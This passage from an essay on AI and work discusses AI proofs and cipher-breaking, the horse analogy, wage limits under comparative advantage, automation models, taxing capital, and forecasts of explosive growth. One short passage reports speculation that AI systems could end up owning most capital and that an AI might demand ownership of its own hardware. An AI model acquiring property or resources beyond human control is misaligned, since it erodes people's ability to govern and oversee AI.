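At least until recently, people could help the models with good directions. *Even more on AI and math* describes a researcher who tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on two of his own open problems without success. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then gave the same model one of the problems and suggested which kind of proof to try first, and it succeeded on the first attempt, in nearly an hour. O'Donnell did not work in that area, so he resembled the amateurs who won at freestyle chess through a better method. *Even more on AI and math* also reports that the researcher struggled to understand more than seven pages of proof.

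It is unclear how much such help still matters. Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not disclosed how it chose its problems or how often its models failed. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much human selection contributed to the 372 successes.

Nicholas Williams pointed out in the same collection that mathematicians also decide which conjectures are worth making, and argued that the goal must always be human understanding. Buzzard rejects the charge that mathematicians invented this view once machines could prove theorems, tracing it to a 1994 essay by William Thurston. He says the best human results have always brought new understanding as well as a new fact. By contrast, AI proofs have often come with a poor explanation or none.

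It seems risky to rely on poor writing, since Moshkovitz could already get a clearer statement by asking a model. Roman Sauer, who found his own favourite technique in two of OpenAI's solutions, warned colleagues that retreating to whatever still looked distinctively human would leave them a shrinking role. People may still want to understand mathematics even if AI explains it better than any professor, but that desire does not by itself create paid research posts.

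The accounts are too recent to show what will happen to employment. Universities also pay mathematicians to teach, so they would not necessarily lose their jobs at once if proving theorems became less valuable. Henry Bradford worried more about recruitment, since talented young people may no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

### Historical codebreakers

Until 2026, a small group of hobbyists and scholars did most of the work on undeciphered historical letters. The patent engineer Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. In February he reported in Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) that Sergey Ryabov had solved one from 1574. The coded passage may have been too short to break by analysis, but Ryabov found another letter, from 1578, with the solution written in the margin.

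By mid-October, people using AI had cracked most of the old ciphers on the list, nearly all of them within about a month. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. He needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. He then asked Tomokiyo, a codebreaker, to verify the result. Tomokiyo was excited to see old problems solved but had mixed feelings about how easy it had been, and another codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

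Historians mainly want to read the letters, so AI that decodes them may create more work for historians, as cheaper bank branches did for tellers. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, used the new models to decode seventeenth-century letters and thinks that groups of historians using these models would make many discoveries. He says the models do best when experts have already identified a problem, the records are online, and someone can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Historians still choose the questions and judge the less clear-cut answers.

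Codebreakers cannot protect their hobby as chess players protected theirs, because a cipher can be solved for the first time only once, while people can keep playing new games of chess after a computer wins one. Wilton makes a similar complaint about open problems, which he calls a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. Aaronson argues that banning AI from these problems would not work either, because anyone with a subscription will soon be able to try them. People could still solve old ciphers for pleasure without looking up the answer, as they do crosswords, but they would lose the satisfaction of finding something nobody knew.

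### Which reasons would survive more capable AI?

If AI also became better at the tasks people do alongside it, people could no longer stay in these fields by adding something it lacked. This has happened with a single task in centaur chess, where people and computers play as teams. It would happen to radiologists if AI handled unusual scans, advised other doctors and talked to patients better than they did.

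People can continue to prefer other people however much the machines improve, as they have in chess. That preference might support many performers, carers, teachers and priests. But only a few chess players earn a good living from playing, and most of the millions who enjoy the game pay to take part or play for free. Preferences can also change, as they did among bank customers who turned out to want convenience more than conversation. People who prefer human service also need money to pay for it. If most of them had lost their wages and had no other income, they could not keep one another in work.

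Legal requirements depend on people keeping enough authority to make and enforce them. Pressure to repeal them would also grow as AI improved. If software missed fewer cancers than doctors, a rule that let doctors overrule it could lead to more deaths, and patients might campaign against the rule. Hospitals and firms in countries that kept such rules might also fall behind those elsewhere.

A law can protect someone's job without keeping them in control of the decisions. Suppose a radiologist must sign every report but can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. The radiologist keeps a salary and carries the legal blame, while the AI in effect makes the diagnosis. The coexistence pattern would fully hold only if the radiologist could really check or refuse the AI's decision.

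## Would people still earn a living if machines could do every task?

People who doubt that displaced workers will always find other work often point to horses. Between 1840 and 1900, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold, to more than 21 million, even though railways had replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person had held steady or risen for about 600 years, first in England and later in America. Then cars and tractors spread, and by 1960 only about three million horses remained.

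In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production in the same way that horses had lost theirs to tractors. According to *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), smaller oat rations for horses might have delayed the tractor but would not have stopped it. The equivalent for human workers would be a pay cut. Leontief also joked that horses might have got money out of Congress if they could have voted.

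In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015), MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out that people, unlike horses, own property, vote, can revolt, and often want other people's company. The wish for company keeps some jobs for people, as it has for chess players. Property and votes could give people an income without a job. But they rejected the common argument that people will always have work because human wants are unlimited. Even unlimited demand for transport would not have helped horses once engines could supply it.

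Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that horses had basically one job, while people do thousands. Demand for human labour would reach zero only if no purchase anywhere involved a person at any stage, including shipping the product or cleaning the building where it was made. That is hard to imagine, but demand for horses did not reach zero either, and wages could fall below what people need to live on long before demand for human labour disappeared.

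### Comparative advantage and the limit on wages

Even if machines were better than people at everything, people could still have useful work because of comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower cost in other goods forgone than another producer. Suppose an hour of AI time and an hour of human time can produce these amounts:

| | Research | Care | Research forgone for each unit of care |
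|---|---|---|---|
| One AI-hour | 100 units | 20 units | 5 units |
| One human hour | 1 unit | 2 units | 0.5 units |

The AI is better than people at both research and care, but people give up less research to provide the same care, so they specialise in care. An hour of human care saves the AI six minutes, in which it can do 10 units of research. The person could have done only 1 unit of research in that hour.

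Everyone therefore has something worth doing, but it may not pay well. Two units of care take the AI only 0.1 hours, so nobody would pay a person more for them than the price of 0.1 AI-hours. If an AI-hour costs $40, the human wage cannot exceed $4 an hour. If an AI-hour costs $1, it cannot exceed 10 cents. The general rule is

`human wage ≤ price of an AI-hour × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour)`

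where both outputs are for the same task. The rule assumes that customers do not mind who does the work and that employers are free to use AI. A preference for human carers, or a law requiring them, could keep wages higher.

Whether someone could live on 10 cents an hour depends on what it would buy. If AI produced everything and nothing else were scarce, prices would fall along with the price of an AI-hour. An hour's wage would still buy 2 units of care or 10 units of research, as much as $4 did before. But food and housing also require land and energy, which could stay expensive or become more so. Someone earning 10 cents an hour could then afford plenty of research but not enough food.

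### Would computing power stay scarce?

The best-known optimistic argument comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI might become better than people at every task. But AI, unlike people, needs computing power, or "compute", which is always limited, so using AI for one task means giving up whatever else it could have done.

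In his example, a certain amount of compute could provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor could provide $200 worth. But if the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. If AI made society extremely rich, patients might happily pay $2,000 for the appointment.

The example assumes the AI still has engineering work worth $2,000 to do. If there were enough chips to do all of that work, and the next best use of the compute were worth only $100, the AI could see the patient for $100. The human doctor, who provides a fifth as much care, could then charge at most $20. Noah Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, which creates more demand for AI and keeps pushing up the value of its best uses. Extra wealth probably would create new uses, but the price of compute would not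 necessarily keep rising.

He also explains why comparative advantage failed to protect horses. They could still pull things, but stables took up city land and looking after the animals took people's time. Cars made better use of that land and time. People and AI might compete for energy in the same way, and AI's owners could in principle bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that the argument for good jobs holds only if something limits AI without limiting people. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

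He sees chip-making as a natural limit on compute in the near future. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. This is a reason to expect compute to stay scarce for some time, but its supply isn't fixed like that of land, because people can build more chip factories.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, builds on that difference. He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output:

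`Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c`

- `Y` is output and `A` is the level of technology.
- `L` is labour, including AI that can replace workers completely.
- `K` is capital, such as factories and roads.
- `W` is land, or any other resource that investment cannot increase.
- The exponents `a`, `b` and `c` add up to 1 and show how much each input matters.

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output. Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas production function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for a fixed factor such as land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to about 6 percent of its former level. If capital also grows by a factor of 1,000, the wage only halves, and doubling productivity would then restore it.

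These illustrative numbers show why Barnett treats the short run and the long run separately. In the short run, wages could fall if compute grows much faster than railways and power lines. But AI could also speed up construction and research, so he thinks wages might hold up or even rise for many years. In the long run, he expects technology to reach physical limits. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding AI workers to the same amount of land lowers wages.

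If all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labour becomes scarce again. If AI can replace people, wages can fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because it implies only that people gain from trade, not that they gain enough to live on.

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. His formula alone cannot produce these odds, which also reflect his views on when AI will be able to do all work, how far laws will protect jobs, and whether customers will prefer human workers. His long-run argument is stronger than his dates, because AI would have to expand a great deal before land became scarce enough to outweigh the gains from better technology.

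### Two models of full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents the most detailed model of how wages might behave on the way to full automation. The model breaks work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another.

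At first, people earn more than machines because workers are scarce in the tasks only people can do. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same number of workers are left with fewer tasks of their own. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, and some have to compete with machines for the other tasks. They can earn only what a machine earns, and since the model lets workers switch freely between tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level.

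Investment pulls the other way, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race between automation and investment:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, forever | rise with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | every task | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
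| AGI in 5 years | every task | collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The "collapse" in wages is a drop of nearly two-thirds, not a fall to zero. The model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, which falls to 0.5. In both AGI scenarios, output grows by 18 percent a year in the long run. Labour's share of income starts at 66 percent and heads towards zero, because the wage stays at 0.5 while the number of machines keeps growing.

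The results depend on what else the model includes. If a fixed resource such as minerals earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, where some tasks always remain for people. If machines also speed up research, wages do better. Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs".

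*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies where the economy ends up and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. It assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. It also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both compute and labour doubles output.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, does not. His model has these results:

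- AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.
- A worker's wage is at most the value of the compute it would take to do the same work.
- The price of compute, measured in goods, settles at a fixed level, so wages stop growing even though output does not.
- Labour's share of income approaches zero.
- Workers' total pay is at least as high as it was before AI.

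The second result is the wage limit from the care example, applied to the whole economy. The third result falls between Noah Smith's view and his critics' view, because compute never becomes worthless but its price does not rise forever.

Labour's share shrinks because human brainpower stays about the same while compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those estimates, eight billion brains still have far more computing power than all the computers. But computers might eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, and human brains would then add almost nothing to the total.

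To show that total pay would not fall, Restrepo imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they work as people did before AI. They would produce output worth at least their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone as productively as they can.

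The argument fails if the zone also needs land or minerals that the AI economy can outbid it for. Restrepo acknowledges this, and adds that wages and rents together would still rise, though that would be little comfort to a worker who rents. The argument also applies to workers only as a group, so a person whose skill becomes cheap to automate could still lose a lot. Restrepo expects gradual changes if compute limits AI, and sudden losses for some workers if compute is plentiful and automation has to wait for better algorithms.

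The two models appear to disagree about wages mostly because they start from different economies. Korinek and Suh start with one already full of machines, in which people earn extra because machines cannot do everything, while Restrepo starts with one in which computers do no work. In Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage after the collapse equals what people would earn if there were no machines. Full automation could therefore leave workers no worse off than they would be without machines, but much worse off than they are today.

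In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also think that materials such as rare earths may limit growth whatever AI can do, and that AI's owners might gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid the full value of their work.

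Two papers suggest that the earlier stages of automation are better for workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that for any amount of capital per worker, wages peak at a certain level of labour's share of income. Above that level, more automation raises wages even as it lowers labour's share. They estimate that labour's share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and that its fall produced 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear for people, and about 60 percent if new tasks balance automation.

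People still do a large part of the work in both papers, so neither overturns the results for full automation. Wages could rise for years before machines took over the last tasks, so rising wages would not show that people could still earn a living afterward.

### Which of these results need robots?

The horse comparison holds in full only if machines can do physical work as well as think. Restrepo's main results also depend on this, since he assumes that computers can control whatever equipment a job requires. Barnett defines AGI to include physical labour, which is broader than the definition used here. In the care example, the cost of an AI-hour would have to include a robot able to lift a patient.

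If AI could do all mental work but robots remained bad at physical work, people would still have the physical tasks, and labour's share of income would not have to approach zero. Korinek and Suh's burst of automation could describe this case, with wages falling at first and recovering later if investment caught up while robots were still limited.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a milder outcome. In its most extreme scenario, American output is 32 percent higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have without it. For example, if AI replaced accountants, plumbers could do very well, at least until many accountants retrained as plumbers.

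### Living without wages

Retired people already live without wages, on pensions, savings and help from the state. If machines produced far more than people do now, everyone could in principle live the same way. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people could live on other income. All three have a stake in this view because they work for a company that is trying to automate jobs, but their economic reasoning is sound. Whether most people end up better off depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax them.

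If ownership of capital stayed as it is now, most people would get very little. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or strong redistribution prevent it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and wages rose. If robots could use the hammers, this check on inequality would disappear, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

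They give these figures for the ownership of public company shares by American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks owned |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54 percent |
| Next 9 percent | 39 percent |
| Next 40 percent | 6 percent |
| Poorest 50 percent | 1 percent |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their money in a house, which would not help run an automated economy. The rich also tend to save more and get better returns, partly because many private companies are open only to large investors. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the wealth gap to keep widening. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, since cheap labour would no longer attract investment.

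Even a small fraction of a huge economy's income could be a decent living. If all income came from shares and ownership stayed as it is, households in the poorer half would receive, on average, a fiftieth of the average income. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold for them to reach today's average income, which would take about 24 years at the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. Households with no shares would get nothing, however fast the economy grew.

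Taxes could support people who can no longer earn a living from work. If the economy grew tenfold, a 10 percent tax on all income, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier in one way than it is now, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work. They propose taxing capital heavily, with higher rates on larger fortunes and inheritances.

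Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a small precedent, Alaska's oil dividend, as a model for a "robot dividend". The state puts part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans approved the fund by two to one. But unlike oil companies, which cannot move Alaska's oil fields, the owners of an automated factory can build the next one in another country.

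Full automation would make this kind of tax avoidance easier. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries might respond to a tax in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a 5 percent return, the untaxed country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after around a decade. At a 100 percent return, this would take no more than a year. Factories would also not need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even international waters or space. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would have to be global, and they are not confident that countries could agree on one.

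Governments could tax land and minerals without driving them abroad. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income today, which limits what such a tax could raise. If land became as scarce as Barnett expects in the long run, its owners would receive a much larger share, and the tax could raise much more.

These forecasts of inequality assume that people who start with capital can keep it. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay objected that rapid technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know far more than people about which kinds to buy. On this view, AIs rather than the heirs of today's rich would end up owning nearly everything. Noah Smith also worries that AI might successfully demand to own the equipment it runs on. Current law does not let software own property, so for now an AI can build up wealth only on behalf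 of a person or a company. People would have to keep enough control over governments and courts to preserve that rule, and they would need the same control to tax capital once employers no longer needed their labour.

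## Has technology sped up economic growth before, and could it again?

People who could no longer earn wages might live on a small share of the machines' income, but for most of them that share would be enough only if the economy became many times larger. Explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, would make the economy that large within a few decades. No economy at the technological frontier has ever grown that fast for long, and many economists find the prospect hard to believe. Those who take it seriously also appeal to history, but they start with the Stone Age rather than the power loom, because growth has sped up enormously over that much longer period.

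### Foraging, farming and industry

Robin Hanson based his side of the debate with Yudkowsky on a series of growth modes, which he described in a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fitted three modes, each with a steady growth rate, to estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
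| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The industrial figure comes from Hanson's equations, and the world economy has never doubled that quickly. He has since used a doubling time of about 15 years, which makes the speed-up from farming to industry about 60 times. If a new mode of growth brought another speed-up of 60 to 250 times, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson said only that his fit "weakly suggests" something like this, and the extrapolation is based on only two past transitions.

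The recent record suggests a different forecast. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and electricity, cars and computers did not visibly change that trend. Halperin thinks the forecast depends on whether people anchor to those 150 years or to the longer span of history, in which growth has accelerated. Choosing between the two records is another case of the reference class problem, and it requires some idea of what caused each trend.

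### How growth could feed on itself

The economist Michael Kremer offered a cause in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model combines the Malthusian mechanism, in which better techniques led to more people rather than richer ones, with a simple point about ideas. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population produces more inventions and everyone benefits from each of them. The loop works like this:

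1. Each person has some chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.
2. Better technology produces more food, and the population grows until it has used up the gain.
3. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size.

If `P` is the population, `t` is time and `k` is a constant, the number of people added per year is

`dP/dt = kP × P = kP²`

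Dividing both sides by `P²` shows that `1/P` falls at the constant rate `k`. It therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date `T`:

`1/P = k(T − t)`, so `P = 1/(k(T − t))`

As `t` approaches `T`, the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without limit. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so the population never becomes infinite.

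Kremer found that the world's population growth rate had risen roughly in line with population from prehistory until the 1960s. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age also gave him a natural experiment by cutting some regions off from one another. By 1500, the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. The model predicts this order, though four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in animals that people could tame.

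No real population can become infinite, so the equation has to fail before `T`. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted almost the same curve to world population and calculated that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

Growth stopped following the curve because extra output no longer led to extra people. Once people in industrial countries became richer, they had fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. The supply of ideas kept growing, partly because more people went to university and into research, but no longer fast enough to make economic growth accelerate.

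David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a more flexible version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used output instead of population and allowed for random shocks. Without the shocks, the core of his model is

`growth rate = k × Y^s`

where `Y` is world output and `s` measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If `s` is above zero, output reaches infinity in finite time. If it is zero, growth is steady, and if it is below zero, growth slows down. Roodman let twelve thousand years of data determine `s`, which came out positive, and the median date for infinity was 2047. He took this as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources. By its standards, growth in the nineteenth century was surprisingly fast and growth in recent decades has been surprisingly slow.

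### Why AI might restore the loop

In Kremer's loop, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. AI could provide another route, because a firm can spend output on chips, run more AI researchers on them, and use their ideas to produce more output. Chips can be made in far less than the twenty years it takes a child to grow up, and firms do not want fewer chips as they get richer, whereas families have tended to have fewer children.

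Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, examined this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) and concluded that sufficiently capable AI could plausibly raise world growth to 30 percent a year this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections for Epoch AI in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they concluded that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, mainly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

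In *The Great Inflection?*, from the same year, Besiroglu debated the subject with the economist Matt Clancy. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Besiroglu's main argument rests on the claim that doubling all the buildings, machines and workers in an economy would more than double its output. Doubling them in one factory should double what it makes, since its owner could build a copy next door. But if the whole economy doubled, twice as many people would also be looking for new ideas, and every factory could use what they found. In the twentieth century people could double the machines but not the workers, because human populations can grow by only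 a few percent a year. AI that could replace workers would remove this limit.

Clancy objected that electricity, modern chemistry and computers had also transformed the world without visibly changing the growth rate. Besiroglu replied that none of them was a full substitute for human labour, so the supply of workers still limited growth. This is a good answer because steady growth depended on that limit. Only people could do research and most other work, and nobody could manufacture more people. The steady 2 percent growth rate is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which firms can manufacture the equivalent of workers. Besiroglu also pointed to double-digit growth in China, South Korea and other Asian countries, but that comparison is less helpful because those countries were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

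### Doubts about the ancient record

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised the most thorough historical objections in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Modern estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BCE range from about one million to ten million. Ancient output is even more uncertain, because scholars usually derive it from guesses about population and living standards. Hanson estimates that the foraging economy doubled every 224,000 years, whereas Halperin's chart gives about 100,000. A curve fitted to such numbers partly reflects the assumptions used to produce them.

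The fit also depends on which data researchers use. Garfinkel found that if they estimate the crucial parameter from more recent data, the model may no longer predict a run to infinity (in the notation above, `s` may not be above zero). He also thinks the model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before industrialization. For example, population can rise for centuries as farmers take crops they already know to new land.

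Garfinkel considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a "phase transition", a one-time change of state rather than a point on a smooth curve. Its speed and location both fit this view. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, estimates that growth in economic efficiency rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year within about fifty years of 1800, and says the change has resisted simple explanation. Britain had around 1 percent of the world's people and China about a third, so if population were the deciding factor, industry should have been much more likely to start in China. Yet most economic historians doubt that China was anywhere near an industrial revolution of its own.

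Ideas cross borders, though, so British inventors could draw on the discoveries of a much larger population. A smooth curve is also simpler than three separate modes, which need extra assumptions about when each began. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports a very crude check in which the Industrial Revolution fell almost exactly on the long-run trend, but it does not offer a considered view.

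If Garfinkel is right, there is no curve for growth to return to, so people cannot forecast an explosion by extending one. AI could still bring about another phase transition, but anyone predicting one would have to argue from what AI can do. The thousands of years of accelerating growth would add little support.

### Harder ideas and unfinished tasks

Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The loop can continue if the number of AI researchers grows fast enough, but each round of ideas then has to raise output enough to fund a larger round of research. If ideas become harder to find faster than output can fund more researchers, growth speeds up for a while and then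 slows again.

The more difficult problem is that research and production consist of many tasks, and AI may not be able to do all of them. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that has gone on for at least 200 years, and ask how such a process can be consistent with steady growth. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy gave a sketch of their answer:

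1. Inventing enough to sustain 2 percent growth requires a large number of tasks, and people cannot skip any of them.
2. Each year every task takes 1 percent more hours, because innovation gets harder.
3. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the tasks that remain.
4. The extra people just make up for the extra difficulty, so growth stays at 2 percent.

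In this model, automation can go on for a century without accelerating growth, which is roughly what happened. If machines do half the tasks instantly and nobody retrains, progress does not speed up, because the other half still take as long as before, but if everyone retrains, the pace of progress doubles. More generally, when machines do a share `a` of the tasks, progress can be 1/(1 − a) times as fast, which is ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent.

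Suppose AI took over 90 percent of the tasks almost at once, and automation then stopped. Growth would jump from 2 percent to about 20 percent. But progress at ten times the usual pace would use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. If each ordinary year's worth of progress makes the tasks 1 percent harder, the pace would fall by half within a decade. By then people would have made about 69 years' worth of ordinary progress, enough to make them nearly four times as rich. So even incomplete automation could bring growth close to explosive if it came quickly, but growth would slow again without further automation.

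Besiroglu replied similarly, estimating that if AI could do 75 percent of the economy's tasks, it might take ten times as many "digital workers" to match the effect of doubling all human workers, but that firms could easily build that many. He argued that to rule out explosive growth, Clancy would have to show either that AI couldn't do a quarter or more of tasks or that automation would take about a century. Clancy answered that firms have always been able to build as many machines as they liked, and have long had good reason to automate the tasks that still needed expensive workers. He said they spent far more on research as a result, but growth did not rise. Besiroglu thought AI was different because earlier engineers had to design a machine for each task and reorganise the factory around it, while one AI system could take over many tasks with little redesign.

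Their disagreement is therefore mostly about speed and coverage, which people can observe. Since 2023, the evidence on cognitive tasks has increasingly supported Besiroglu's view, as the same general models have become good at mathematics, programming and codebreaking. The evidence on physical tasks has shifted much less. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and argue that these would limit a growth explosion.

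Customers can create weak links too. If AI made software almost free, people would spend a smaller share of their income on software and more on houses and haircuts, so growth would depend increasingly on how fast those improved. Farming became a small part of the economy in the same way. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list continued high spending on whatever AI automates as one of five conditions for growth above 10 percent. The others include rapid automation across the whole economy, enough buyers for the output, and no cyberattacks that destroy much of its value. They accept that standard theory allows explosive growth and that AI's abilities are exploding, but they think 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would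 make them ten times as rich.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle makes a related complaint about Anthropic's scenarios, which range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent annual growth. Like most economic studies of AI, they estimate how much more people could produce, and few studies ask what people would want the extra output for. She notes that broadband added only about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Her question is a serious one for the next few years, but it matters less in the long run, since most of the world is still poor and people still need better medicine.

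### How large was the industrial jump?

Even the Industrial Revolution, the most familiar acceleration, looks large or small depending on how people measure it. *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) starts with British income per person, which grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by 1.02 percent a year between 1850 and 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. People who expect explosive growth often argue that anyone in the 1700s would have thought a forecast of this acceleration absurd, and would have been wrong.

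Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading because growth used to be very low and very erratic. Ten times the old average was only 0.7 percent, and growth exceeded that in many individual years. Ten times today's average is about 20 percent, which rich countries almost never reach in any single year. Someone who forecast 1 percent growth in the 1700s was therefore predicting a rate that people had often seen, though it had not lasted.

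Clancy proposes measuring the jump against the standard deviation of growth, which is roughly how far growth strays from its average in a typical year. Suppose the standard deviation was once 3 percentage points and is now 2. A lasting rise of 1 point then would be equivalent to two-thirds of a point now. Using the real data, he finds that an equivalent of the Industrial Revolution would raise growth in today's richest countries to about 2.8 percent.

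Other yardsticks give very different answers for an economy that now grows by 2 percent a year:

| How to measure the industrial jump | Equivalent growth today |
|---|---|
| As a multiple of 0.07 percent | about 29 percent |
| As a multiple of Halperin's pre-industrial rate, 0.01 percent | about 200 percent |
| In percentage points added | about 3 percent |
| In standard deviations (Clancy) | about 2.8 percent |

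Estimates of how many times faster growth became are unreliable because the starting rate was so close to zero. Changing the estimate of medieval growth by 0.06 percentage points changes the multiple sevenfold, and a difference that small is far too small for any historian to be sure of.

Clancy's yardstick has a different flaw. It depends on how much growth varied from year to year, which in a farming economy was largely due to the weather. If medieval harvests had been twice as erratic, his method would make the Industrial Revolution look half as large, even though factories would have changed people's lives just as much. Small differences in growth also add up. At 0.07 percent a year, income takes about 990 years to double, and at 1.02 percent it takes 68. Going from 2 to 2.8 percent only shortens the doubling time from 35 years to 25, which doesn't seem like an equivalent change.

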